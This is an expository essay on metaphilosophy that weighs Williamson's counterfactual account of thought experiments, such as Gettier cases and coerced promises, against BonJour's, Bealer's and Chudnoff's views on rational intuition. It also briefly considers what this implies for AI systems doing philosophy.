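# Whether philosophical skill is ordinary reasoning or a distinct intellectual capacity

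## The question and the terms it needs

One dispute in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people do it, is about which mental abilities philosophers use. On one view, a person who works on free will or the nature of knowledge reasons in the same way as a detective or a chemist, but more patiently and about stranger subjects. Rival views are that philosophy requires a special faculty of insight, or that it is an exercise of the understanding of words and concepts that any competent speaker has. A more pessimistic view is that some philosophical problems are beyond human minds. The dispute is old, but it now also affects what people should expect in philosophy from AI systems that reason well in other fields.

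### A promise made under threat

Suppose a robber holds a gun to a man's head, and the man promises to pay him a thousand pounds next week. Does the promise bind him? Promises already puzzle philosophers, and threats make the puzzle harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), a promise seems to create an obligation by an act of will alone, which David Hume compared to transubstantiation.

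Philosophers usually say that coerced agreements do not bind, and many add that they are not agreements at all. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) sets out a common argument for the stronger claim. The argument is that a genuine agreement by its nature creates a moral obligation to keep it, but an apparent agreement made under coercion creates no such obligation, so nobody can make a genuine agreement under coercion. Gilbert rejects this conclusion and also holds that coerced agreements do carry obligations. She thinks that coercion affects promises in essentially the same way.

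Gilbert objects that people normally know when they have made an agreement. If Mike offers to walk the dog at three provided Jane feeds it at five, and Jane says that's fine, both know they have agreed. If the argument were right, they would first have to judge whether any pressure on them amounted, morally, to coercion, which can be difficult. She also points out that "He forced me to agree" sounds natural and seems to presuppose that an agreement took place. Gilbert then considers a second argument, that agreements are voluntary by definition and coerced acts are not voluntary. She imagines Betty, who signs a hidden contract because a trickster has led her to think she is giving an autograph. Betty never decided to sign the contract. If someone held a gun to her head, she might well decide to sign, however unwillingly, and it would then be much harder to say that she did not agree.

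Hume used a different pair of cases, in a passage reproduced on a Pomona College page. A dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee for curing him is bound to pay, while a man who promises money to a robber is not, although their situations are similar and both act from fear. Hume concluded that the obligation of promises is an artificial contrivance for the convenience of society, since the act of promising alone would not explain why we treat the two men so differently. Philosophers still disagree about coerced promises. *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai 2019) defends Thomas Hobbes's view that they do confer rights, against Seana Shiffrin, who denies this but thinks that such a promise can still change the victim's moral position if the victim proposed it.

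Most of the abilities used here look familiar. Gilbert and Hume imagine situations and compare them. Gilbert also relies on knowing how people use "agree" and "forced", follows a short inference, and catches an ambiguity in "voluntary". The source of the verdict that the victim owes the robber nothing is less clear. It doesn't come from an experiment or a dictionary, and the argument above uses it as a premise, so it can't come from that argument either. It could come from moral upbringing, from understanding what an obligation is, or from some direct insight into moral truth. The rival accounts of philosophy differ mostly in how they explain verdicts like this one.

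### Necessity, the a priori, intuition and concepts

Philosophers call a verdict on a described situation a case judgement. They also call it an intuition, often meaning only that it came without conscious reasoning. *Rational intuition* is a stronger notion, a supposed mental state in which a proposition seems true, or necessarily true, through thought alone. Someone can make case judgements while doubting that any such state exists.

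A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been false, and *contingent* if it could have been. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2007) illustrates the difference in *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*. Henry VIII could have had more than six wives, but three plus three could not have been more than six. Much of philosophy concerns necessity. For example, a philosopher who asks what a promise is wants to know what any promise would have to be like, including promises nobody has made.

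Necessity is about how things could have been, while *a priori* describes how somebody knows something. A person knows something a priori if the justification does not rely on experience as evidence, even if they needed experience to learn the words. A child learns "three" and "plus" from other people, but nobody justifies a sum by citing counts of apples. Much philosophy seems a priori in this sense, though Williamson doubts that the line between a priori and other knowledge matters very much.

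To have a concept is, roughly, to be able to think of something as a thing of a certain kind. Someone who has the concept of a promise can tell promises from predictions and can see that breaking a promise means failing to do what was promised. *Conceptual competence* is the understanding a person needs to count as having a concept or grasping a word. The first premise of the argument against coerced agreements appeals to this competence. Calling the link between agreement and moral obligation a conceptual matter suggests that anyone who properly understands "agreement" is in a position to see the link. Gilbert seems to understand the word but does not see the link, and philosophers disagree about what such a refusal to accept it proves.

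### Three claims that can come apart

People who say philosophy is "just reasoning" may mean any of three things. The *same-capacity claim* is that philosophy uses the same mental abilities as everyday life and science. The *same-method claim* is that philosophers find and test answers in broadly the same ways as other inquirers. The *carry-over claim* is that what improves reasoning in general, in people or machines, improves philosophy at a comparable rate.

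Philosophy could share a capacity with ordinary reasoning, share its method, or improve along with it, and none of these guarantees another. Mathematicians and historians presumably have the same mental abilities, yet mathematicians prove theorems and historians read archives, so people with shared abilities can use different methods. A philosopher could also believe in a special faculty of insight and still share a method with astronomers, by treating the faculty's verdicts as data that a theory ought to fit. A special faculty might also improve whenever general reasoning did, in which case improvement would carry over even though the capacities were distinct.

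For predictions about AI, the most important step is the inference that skill carries over between tasks that use the same capacity. An example from outside philosophy shows why this inference fails. Long-range political forecasting uses ordinary reasoning. Someone estimating how likely a country is to test a nuclear weapon in the next 25 years thinks about its rivals, its laboratories and what similar countries have done, then does some arithmetic. If the chance of an event in any one year is *f*, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A risk of 1% a year is therefore about 63% over a century. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. Both are mistakes in ordinary reasoning that ordinary teaching can correct.

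Long-range forecasting is hard to practise because the results arrive so late. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could grade in full until 2022. A forecaster who makes a first 25-year prediction at thirty learns the outcome at fifty-five, which leaves time for perhaps one more attempt. The study used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On changes to national borders, specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within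 chance.

Tetlock and colleagues expected the value of expertise to depend on whether experts get the feedback they need to turn knowledge into accurate judgements. Their data are consistent with that idea but don't test it. The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and people answered quickly. The study also compared groups instead of following individuals over the years, so it didn't measure how quickly anyone improved. The claim that long-range forecasters improve slowly is inferred from how little feedback they get.

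There is good evidence that they have little. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews past exercises and finds that many forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Even for the most prominent studies, the reviewer found no sign that the people or funders behind them had later checked the forecasts. More recently, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But it is still unknown how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over somewhat longer periods, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* defers that comparison to questions that resolve by 2030.

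A better reasoner may well make better 25-year forecasts, even if none of their forecasts has ever been scored. But the fact that forecasting uses ordinary reasoning does not determine how much better the forecasts will be, or how soon. People can improve at very different rates in two activities that draw on the same abilities, because improvement also depends on how people find out that they were wrong.

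### The main positions

*Anti-exceptionalism* is the view that philosophy differs from other inquiries no more than they differ from one another, and *exceptionalism* denies this. Williamson is the best-known anti-exceptionalist. He holds that philosophy grows by the relentless use of "quite ordinary human cognitive skills", above all skill with *counterfactual conditionals*, statements about what would be true if something else were true ("if I had flicked the switch, the light would have gone off"). Laurence BonJour defends rational intuition as a source of knowledge. Frank Jackson defends conceptual analysis, in which philosophers make progress on many questions by drawing out what people already understand by their words. W. V. Quine represents *metaphilosophical naturalism*, the view that philosophy is continuous with the sciences in aims, evidence and standards. Colin McGinn argues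 for *cognitive closure* about consciousness. A mind is closed to a problem if its makeup prevents it from forming the concepts or theories that would solve it.

Some of these positions are compatible. A naturalist and an anti-exceptionalist can agree about nearly everything, although an anti-exceptionalist can also say that philosophy resembles mathematics more than laboratory science. Someone who believes in closure can fully accept the same-capacity claim and add that our ordinary abilities are unsuited to some problems. None of the five positions, as stated, is about rates of improvement, so the carry-over claim needs separate evidence.

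### Language models and the choice of cases

Some of that evidence comes from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to compute how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. This stage alone produces a system that continues text in the manner of its sources, including their errors. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people who rate or compare the answers, usually through a second model trained to predict their ratings. It may also be a *verifiable reward*,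 which the model receives when an automatic check, such as a software test or a proof checker, accepts its answer. A proof checker does not consider whether a proof is persuasive. No comparable program exists for checking whether a promise to a robber is binding, so a developer who wants to train a model on that question has to rely on a person's judgement or another model's.

The question matters in practice because AI systems may come to advise on, or make, decisions that depend on philosophical questions, and *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats giving such systems suitable aims as partly a philosophical problem. In an interview with the research group Forethought, the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed whether the wisdom of AI systems will lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that philosophical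 competence might come by default with general intelligence, but finds either outcome plausible.

Ten cases bear on the three claims, each concrete enough to show what a person or system did. Four come from philosophy's own practice: verdicts about whether a person in a story knows something, the claim that nothing can be red and green all over, the analysis of everyday concepts, and Alan Turing's account of what it is to compute. Two are bodies of research on people with philosophical training, and one is an argument that human minds cannot solve the problem of consciousness. The remaining three involve AI systems that do mathematics, judge philosophical arguments and write philosophy. The cases from practice bear mostly on capacity and method. Testing carry-over requires comparing people or systems that differ in training or general ability to see whether their philosophy differs accordingly.

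## The stopped clock and other Gettier cases

A woman looks at a clock that shows three and comes to believe, correctly, that it is three o'clock. But the clock stopped exactly 48 hours earlier, and she has no reason to suspect this. The standard verdict is that she does not know that it is three o'clock. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, adapts the story from Bertrand Russell and uses it as a typical Gettier case. Such cases are named after Edmund Gettier, whose short 1963 paper persuaded most philosophers that a popular account of knowledge was wrong.

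On that account, the *justified true belief* analysis, to know something is to believe it, for the belief to be true, and to be justified in believing it. Truth is required because nobody can know a falsehood, and justification is required to rule out lucky guesses. The woman's belief meets all three conditions, because "justified" here means only that she has good reason for her belief and no reason to distrust the clock. If she still lacks knowledge, justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. It may still be necessary, and many philosophers have looked for a fourth condition to add.

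The argument works even if the woman is imaginary. The analysis is meant to define knowledge, so it has to hold for every possible believer, and one possible exception refutes it. This makes the method look peculiar, since an astronomer cannot refute a theory of the planets by describing an imaginary planet. Some philosophers have said that the method relies on rational intuition. Williamson thinks it requires only the ability to judge what would be true in a described situation, which people use every day.

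### The argument in symbols

Williamson's proposal goes back to his lecture *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* (2005), where he argued that philosophers who reason from imaginary examples are applying a general capacity to handle counterfactual conditionals. A Harvard seminar handout, *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), lays out his version of Gettier's argument using three abbreviations. For a person *s* and a proposition *q*, K(s, q) means that s knows q, JTB(s, q) means that s has a justified true belief in q, and GC(s, q) means that s stands to q as the person in the Gettier story stands to her belief. To get GC, one tells the story without prejudging whether its subject knows, then replaces the names and the particular belief with variables.

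1. □∀s∀q [K(s, q) ↔ JTB(s, q)]
2. ◇∃s∃q GC(s, q)
3. ∃s∃q GC(s, q) □→ ∀s∀q (GC(s, q) → [JTB(s, q) ∧ ¬K(s, q)])
4. ◇∃s∃q [JTB(s, q) ∧ ¬K(s, q)]

Line 1 is the analysis being challenged. □ means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every" and ↔ means "if and only if", so the line means that, necessarily, a person knows something if and only if they have a justified true belief in it. In line 2, ◇ means "possibly" and ∃ means "there is", so the line means that someone could be in a Gettier situation.

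Line 3 is the verdict that if anyone were in a Gettier situation, that person would have justified true belief without knowledge. The sign □→ is the counterfactual conditional, the plain arrow is an ordinary "if … then", ∧ is "and", and ¬ is "not". Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, because anything that would be true if something possible happened must itself be possible. It is therefore possible to have a justified true belief without knowledge, which contradicts line 1.

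Line 3 is a counterfactual, so it tolerates remote exceptions. "If I'd dropped the soup bowl, there would've been a mess" can be true even though a passing acrobat could have caught the bowl. A claim of necessity would be simpler, but Williamson thinks it is false that everyone who could possibly fit the story would have justified true belief without knowledge. Stories leave things out, and someone could fit the words of a Gettier story while having odd background beliefs that destroy her justification. A philosopher who tried to list and exclude all such complications would probably miss some.

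### The rock and the bush

In Williamson's main example of how people know counterfactuals, a person in the mountains watches a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have gone otherwise. She imagines the slope without the bush and the rock bouncing down it, and concludes that if the bush had not been there, the rock would have ended in the lake.

Her imagination draws on what she sees of the rock and the slope and on her sense of how nature works, so she doesn't imagine the rock rising into the air or looping the loop, though she could. People constantly predict the paths of moving objects, as they must to catch a ball. Williamson suggests that she uses this ability "offline", cut off from its most direct links with perception. She imagines the rock's first movement with the bush gone, forms an expectation about where it goes next, adds that to the imagined scene, and repeats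 the process until the rock stops. She stipulates only that the bush is absent. If her expectations are roughly right about ordinary rocks, the procedure is worth using.

Williamson doubts that she infers the answer from premises about physics. She may be unable to state the physics she relies on, and it would probably be false if stated as a general theory. People do not normally gain knowledge by deduction from a false premise, yet they do know where a cricket ball will land. He therefore treats everyday physics as a way of forming beliefs that is reliable in familiar conditions.

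Other counterfactuals don't call for prediction. To decide whether a party would have been large if twelve people had come, we imagine the party and judge its size, much as a guest would. Williamson's general description of the procedure covers both examples. The thinker supposes the first part of the conditional and develops the supposition by reasoning, prediction and any other judgements she can make offline. If this leads her to the second part, she accepts the conditional, and if it hasn't after a reasonable time, she rejects it. Sometimes she has to develop the supposition in more than one way. Someone who imagines a tree on this spot a million years ago may picture a palm, but she doesn't conclude that it would have been a palm, because she could as easily have pictured a fir.

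The clock verdict is more like the party judgement than the rock judgement. The thinker supposes that someone reads a stopped clock when it happens to be right, and judges whether that person knows the time. A passer-by could make the same judgement about real people setting their watches by a stopped clock. Williamson (2019), in *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology*, points out that "know" is one of the most common verbs in English. If "he doesn't know that it's three o'clock" is a philosophical judgement, he finds it hard to see which judgements would be unphilosophical.

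Williamson has also put audiences into Gettier cases. He began some lectures by explaining that he was not using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a complete disaster. Later he revealed that he had lied and had never given one. The audience had justifiably believed that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation. This was true, but they had inferred it from a falsehood, so they had not known it. They could reach this verdict about themselves without imagining anyone. According to Williamson, people who distrust verdicts on imaginary Gettier cases are just as uneasy about real ones, which suggests that the imaginary setting is not what bothers them. However, he gives no counts of what his listeners thought, so this is a demonstration rather than an experiment.

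*Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* uses real cases to argue against him. Someone who sees an act and thinks "that was wrong" is not considering what would be so if things were different, so skill with counterfactuals can't explain how she knows that the act was wrong. Presumably, it also can't fully explain how she knows that the same act would be wrong in a story.

This seems correct, and it limits what Williamson can explain by appealing to counterfactuals. They explain how people extend a judgement from real cases to imagined ones, but not how people judge in the first place that someone knows something or has done wrong. This doesn't undermine the same-capacity claim, because people who have never studied philosophy make such judgements constantly. Even if everyday moral judgement depended on some mysterious insight, the claim would still stand, provided that everyone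 had that insight. So a defender of the claim can admit that nobody has yet explained why people judge that a promise made to a robber is not binding.

### The argument from evolution

Williamson was once more sympathetic to intuition. At a workshop in Fribourg in 2002, he described it as a way of knowing, comparable to seeing. When writing up the talk, he looked for simple examples from outside philosophy and kept finding conditionals. The judgement "I am morally obliged to jump into the pond to save the drowning child" is false of anyone who is not beside such a pond, but a person in that situation *would* be obliged to jump in. These examples seemed to be special because of the structure of the statements, and he saw no need to add a special mental state.

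Williamson also thought evolution was unlikely to have produced a mental state used only in philosophy. Survival in the Stone Age presumably depended very little on philosophical skill. Extra mental machinery has drawbacks, and the benefits of machinery useful only in philosophy would hardly have outweighed them. Any human ability for philosophy is therefore probably a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. He compared it to mathematics and natural science, which grew out of more primitive abilities to perceive, count, reason and discuss.

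The argument makes a faculty exclusive to philosophy unlikely, but few defenders of rational intuition need to claim that there is one. They can say that the same insight is used in logic and arithmetic, where it might well have been useful. The argument is also compatible with philosophers becoming unusual through practice. Williamson himself expects that they train and apply ordinary abilities in special ways, as mathematicians do.

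### Necessity as a special case

So far the account covers only line 3. The other lines contain claims about what is possible or necessary, and if judging those took a special faculty, the argument would still depend on one. Williamson argues that such claims are equivalent to counterfactuals. Let ⊥ stand for any contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining".

- □p ↔ (¬p □→ ⊥)
- ◇p ↔ ¬(p □→ ⊥)

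A proposition is necessary if and only if its falsity would lead to a contradiction, and possible if and only if its truth would not.

He derives these from two principles. The first, □(A → B) → (A □→ B), is that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. The second, (A □→ B) → (◇A → ◇B), already used to reach line 4, is that whatever would follow from something possible is possible. Suppose p is necessary. Then ¬p cannot hold, so it cannot hold without a contradiction, and by the first principle a contradiction would follow if p were false. Conversely, suppose a contradiction would follow if p were false. If ¬p were possible, then by the second principle the contradiction would be possible too, which it is not. So ¬p is impossible and p is necessary. The formula for possibility follows, because p is possible just when ¬p is not necessary.

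For example, gold is the element with atomic number 79, and philosophers commonly hold that it could not have been anything else. When people imagine how things might have gone, they don't change the facts about what a substance is made of, so someone who knows enough chemistry and supposes that gold is not that element will reach a contradiction. On this view, a person who can think about how things might have gone with rocks and bushes can already think about necessity. Williamson compares this to logic. People reason from everyday premises to everyday conclusions because it is useful, and the same skill lets them prove logical truths from no premises.

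### Stories that come true in the wrong way

Line 3 can be true despite remote exceptions, but an actual exception makes it false. The philosopher Ichikawa, who first developed this objection with Benjamin Jarvis, describes someone who looks at a clock at 8:28 and believes on that basis that it is 8:28. The clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Suppose a real person somewhere fits this description but knew beforehand exactly when the clock had stopped. He can work out that its reading is correct at that moment, so he knows the time, and line 3 is false.

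It would be odd if a philosopher's argument failed because a stranger had an unusual clock. The philosopher who tells the clock story also has no idea whether anybody in the world fits it in the wrong way. So if line 3 is a premise, she does not seem to know that it is true, yet she does seem to learn from the story that the analysis fails.

Williamson replies first that the context of a conversation often limits whom a speaker is talking about, so a Gettier case on a distant planet may not matter. Where that does not help, he accepts that the philosopher relied on a falsehood, but she can repair the argument by adding to the story that the subject did not know the clock had stopped. He thinks people are too reluctant to admit this sort of small error. Suppose someone claims that every man in the room is wearing a tie. A second person sees a man without one, mistakes him for Dave, and answers,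 "Dave is not." If Dave is wearing a tie, that answer is wrong, even though the second person noticed a real exception.

Ichikawa agrees about Dave but denies that the clock case is similar. A student who hears about the man with the unusual clock can rightly answer that she didn't have that sort of case in mind. She might also amend the story if someone merely pointed out that such a man was *possible*. That possibility would not make line 3 false, so her willingness to amend the story is not evidence that she had made a mistake. Richard Y (2005) similarly argues in the blog post *Counterfactuals and Intuitions* that a case refutes the analysis if it is possible, whether or not the situations closest to the actual world happen to be the right sort.

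Ichikawa and Jarvis replace line 3 with a claim about the story as readers fill it in. Readers of a Gettier case, like readers of fiction, assume many things that the text leaves out. The argument is then that the filled-in scenario, *g*, is possible, and that necessarily, if *g* holds, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge: ◇g and □(g → ∃s∃q [JTB(s, q) ∧ ¬K(s, q)]). Williamson objects that each reader would then have a private argument, depending on how she filled in the details. Ichikawa and Jarvis answer that shared conventions settle most of the details, as they do with novels, and that philosophers sometimes have to clear up misunderstandings.

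Ichikawa and Jarvis seem to have the better account of the verdict's content, because the student doesn't appear to be making a claim about strangers and their clocks. Their account does less to weaken the same-capacity claim, since understanding a story as its teller meant it and judging whether a character knows something are both everyday skills. But their second premise is a claim of necessity, so the same-capacity claim now depends more on whether ordinary thinking can give us knowledge of necessity.

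### Is the special case too special?

Many philosophers once held that people discover what is possible by finding out what they can conceive without contradiction. A familiar objection is that people can conceive of water that contains no oxygen, and pure reasoning reveals no contradiction in the idea, yet most philosophers now think such water is impossible. The same objection could be raised against Williamson's procedure. He accepts that something is possible when he develops the supposition and finds no contradiction in a reasonable time, and he describes the conceivability test as a fallible special case of this.

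A critic can press the complaint as a dilemma about what "a contradiction would follow" means. If it means that one could deduce the contradiction by logic alone, the test wrongly counts it as possible that gold is not element 79. If it means that the contradiction follows once the thinker holds fixed what gold essentially is, the test gives the right answer, but she must be able to tell which facts to hold fixed, and that looks a lot like already knowing what is necessary.

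Williamson answers that people keep the make-up of things constant as part of developing any supposition. They judge a fact necessary at the end of this process, rather than deciding that first and then holding the fact fixed. This is plausible for gold, but harder to extend to abstract questions in metaphysics, such as whether any two objects together make up a third. Everyday thought about rocks and parties gives no obvious guidance on what to hold fixed in such questions.

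The stopped clock case largely avoids this problem. People sometimes look at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, so nobody needs a subtle test of conceivability to accept line 2. Williamson himself recommends more caution about the stranger thought experiments in metaphysics than about realistic ones in the theory of knowledge and moral philosophy.

*On Williamson's Armchair Philosophical Knowledge* (2022) raises the further objection that a method reliable for counterfactuals may be unreliable for claims about necessity, even if each of those claims is logically equivalent to some counterfactual. An example that Williamson uses for another purpose shows how this can happen. Someone counts seventeen tiles along each side of a square floor and knows that there are 17² tiles on it. If he is bad at multiplication, he may not know that there are 289, although the two statements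 are true in exactly the same circumstances. Roca-Royes (2011) stresses that Williamson's account must cover the peculiar counterfactuals that are equivalent to claims of necessity as well as the everyday ones that motivate it.

Williamson replies that nobody can separate out the peculiar suppositions in advance. Suppose that the next village has a barber who lives there and shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. This sounds ordinary until someone asks who shaves the barber, since he shaves himself if and only if he does not. A person who can develop ordinary suppositions can develop this one and find the contradiction. Williamson adds that people are not strikingly worse at deducing contradictions than at other deductions, though he concedes that their reliability varies with what they suppose.

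His reply makes it credible that people think about necessity with ordinary abilities, but it doesn't establish that they do so reliably. The same ability can be reliable for judging rocks and unreliable for judging remote metaphysical possibilities.

### Shortcuts that mislead

The equivalences also require that every counterfactual with an impossible first part be true. Suppose someone has just answered "11" to "What is 5 + 7?" but misremembers his answer as "13". He remarks, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right." This sounds false, but Williamson has to call it true. Berto, French and colleagues defend the common-sense view that some such conditionals are true and others false. If they are right, the first principle in the derivation fails, and the equivalences lose their support.

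Williamson's response led him to a theory of philosophical error. He proposes that people assess conditionals by a *heuristic*, a mental shortcut that works in most cases but not all. They suppose the first part, judge the second part on that supposition, and apply that judgment to the whole conditional. Anyone who accepts "if A, then C" this way will reject "if A, then not C". The shortcut is safe when A is possible but breaks down when A is impossible, as proofs by contradiction show. To refute a hypothesis, a mathematician may prove both that some statement R would hold if the hypothesis were true and that R would not hold if the hypothesis were true. She needs both conditionals, but the shortcut would make her reject one of them.

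Williamson now suspects that many philosophical paradoxes have this kind of origin. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Someone who applies that principle thousands of times will conclude that a single grain is a heap. On his account, the principle is a policy of ignoring small differences, which gives the right result almost every time but fails when people apply it repeatedly. He compares paradoxes to visual illusions, which are probably by-products of shortcuts in the visual system.

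If that is right, the capacities that philosophers share with everyone else also cause some of their mistakes, and comparing groups of people may not expose them. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published surveys that seemed to show ethnic differences in verdicts on standard thought experiments about knowledge. Joshua Knobe, in the exchange that Williamson replied to in 2019, argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust across demographic differences. But agreement would not prove a verdict true, since all humans may share the same faulty shortcut. The lecture trick does not help either, because a person who uses the same shortcut to judge a real case and an imagined one will make the same mistake in both.

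Williamson takes his remedy from the sciences, which have long worked with imperfect data. Scientists try to avoid *overfitting*, which is making a theory so complicated that it matches every data point, including the wrong ones. Philosophers who adjust a theory to fit every case judgement run the same risk, and he thinks some theories of the word "if" already show signs of it. When a judgement conflicts with a simple, powerful theory, he would sometimes keep the theory and reject the judgement. He does not reject the verdict on the stopped clock, but his theory of heuristics implies that the verdict needs more support than its obviousness.

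The person on the mountain could check her answer by removing the bush and rolling similar rocks down the slope. People who are bad at predicting where objects will go soon find out. A judgment about whether the woman knew the time can't be checked this way, even if it uses equally ordinary abilities. Gettier cases therefore support the same-capacity claim but don't bear on the carry-over claim. Williamson's argument is about what people do when they judge such cases, and neither he nor his critics test whether stronger reasoners judge them better than weaker ones.

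## Whether anything can be red and green all over

Nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. Laurence BonJour used this proposition in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) to illustrate what philosophers have traditionally called rational insight (Morlock 2006). Someone who understands the proposition thinks of one surface completely covered by each colour and seems to see that this could not happen. A survey of painted surfaces would add little, since it could only show that no surface so far has been both.

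The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts the proposition that nothing can be red and green all over at once with the fact that some tomatoes are red all over now but were green all over weeks ago. People learn that fact by watching tomatoes, but they apparently know a priori that no tomato is both colors all over at once.

The example also differs from "all bachelors are unmarried". That sentence is *analytic*, meaning that replacing a word with a synonym turns it into a truth of logic, "all unmarried men are unmarried". No such replacement is obvious for "red". If its definition included "not green", it would presumably also have to include "not blue" and "not yellow", and the definitions of those colours would have to exclude red in turn. BonJour therefore thinks the insight is about the colours themselves. He takes it to be a direct grasp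 of how things must be, although he accepts that an apparent insight can be mistaken. Robert Audi's theory is very similar, but as *Necessity and Rational Insight* (2003) explains, only BonJour requires the thinker to see that the proposition is necessary. Both require her to see that it is true or likely to be true.

### Smoke on a hill

BonJour's main argument for rational insight is about inference in general. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, he calls it "extremely simple". Suppose a woman sees smoke above a hill and concludes that there is a fire. She has observed only smoke, so she needs a reason to think that smoke of that kind probably comes from a fire. She may remember earlier fires on other hills, but applying those memories to this hill is another step beyond what she has observed.

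Suppose everything she has ever observed goes into one long premise, *O*, and her conclusion is *C*. She needs a reason to think that if *O* is true, *C* is at least probable. No observation can supply that reason, because all her observations are already in *O*. So unless she has a reason that doesn't depend on experience, she has none. Forrai (2008), in *Legyünk racionalisták?*, reports that BonJour thinks people could know practically nothing without rational insight.

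This makes it hard to trust inference while rejecting every kind of a priori justification. But the justification may not have to come from an act of insight. The woman might be justified because she follows a rule that is in fact reliable, or because following certain rules is part of understanding words like "if" and "probably". BonJour would reject the appeal to reliability alone, since he thinks she must be able to see for herself that her conclusion is likely. He says little about what this seeing consists of, replying that nobody has explained consciousness either and people still believe in it. But nearly everyone agrees that they are conscious, while many philosophers doubt that they have rational insights.

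### A falsehood that still seems true

George Bealer, another defender of rational intuition, uses a case in which intuition goes wrong. It seems that any condition determines a set. For example, the condition of being a planet determines the set of planets. The general principle, *naive comprehension*, is that for every condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Most familiar sets are not members of themselves, since the set of planets is not a planet. So consider the condition of not being a member of oneself, and let *R* be the set it determines. With ∈ for "is a member of" and ∉ for "is not a member of":

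1. ∀x (x ∈ R ↔ x ∉ x)
2. R ∈ R ↔ R ∉ R
3. R ∈ R ∧ R ∉ R

Naive comprehension guarantees a set that fits line 1. Line 2 applies line 1 to *R* itself, and line 3 follows because *R* must either be a member of itself or not, and each option implies the other. This is Russell's paradox. It resembles the village barber puzzle, which people can resolve by denying that the barber exists. Denying that *R* exists, however, requires giving up naive comprehension, so the principle is false.

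Bealer knows this and does not believe the principle, but it still seems true to him. He calls this kind of seeming an intuition. In his part of *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, a symposium with P. F. Strawson, he compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after someone has measured them. He also believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they seem to him neither true nor false. Belief and intuition can therefore each occur without the other. For an intuition to be a priori, what seems true must also seem necessary. The expectation that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it doesn't qualify, because it is easy to see that the house *could* stay up.

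Koksvik (2011), in *Intuition, Belief and Rational Criticisability*, thinks this argument is inconclusive. People sometimes have contradictory beliefs, so Bealer might believe naive comprehension and also believe that it is false. Koksvik repairs the argument by asking whether Bealer can be criticised as irrational. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but someone to whom a known falsehood still seems true is not, just as nobody is irrational for seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal.

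### A smile and a formula

An experience that is supposed to justify belief needs a fuller description than "seeming true". In *The nature of intuitive justification*, Elijah Chudnoff (2010) tries to give one, starting from sight. A man who sees his friend smile seems to see *that* she is smiling and also seems to see the smile, which makes it true that she is smiling. He may also seem to see that she is happy, but the smile is only evidence of that. Chudnoff thinks perception justifies belief because it includes experiences of the first kind, in which a person seems to be aware of what makes a proposition true. He argues that intuitions include them too.

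In one of his examples, Albert considers the claim that the larger of two numbers is the average of their sum and their difference:

max(m, n) = [(m + n) + |m − n|] / 2

For 7 and 3, the sum is 10 and the difference is 4, and half of their total, 14, is 7. At first the general claim seems neither true nor false to Albert. Then he notices that the sum is the larger number plus the smaller, and that the difference is how far the smaller number falls short of the larger. Adding the sum and the difference therefore gives twice the larger number. A critic could say that Albert has just inferred the formula. Chudnoff replies that Albert's reflections did more than supply premises, because they also gave him a clearer grasp of the operation, so that he seems to be aware of what makes the formula true. The same account would presumably apply to someone who thinks about what red and green are like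 and seems to see why they exclude each other.

Richard Manning, commenting on Chudnoff's later book *Intuition*, thinks everything else in the book depends on the claim that intuitions present abstract truth-makers. Witmer has doubts about the same part of the theory in *Chudnoff on the Awareness of Abstract Objects*. The claim needs care because no fact makes naive comprehension true, so Bealer can at most *seem* to be aware of one. In his 2010 paper, Chudnoff claims only this seeming awareness for intuition in general. Albert reaches his intuition by elementary arithmetic, so even if Chudnoff describes the experience correctly, he hasn't shown that it comes from anything other than ordinary abilities.

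### Bealer against empiricism

Bealer's best-known argument is that people who reject intuition as evidence undermine their own position. He argues against a form of empiricism that he attributes to Quine. It holds that only experience counts as evidence, that a theory is justified if it belongs to the simplest overall explanation of the evidence, and that the natural sciences are that explanation.

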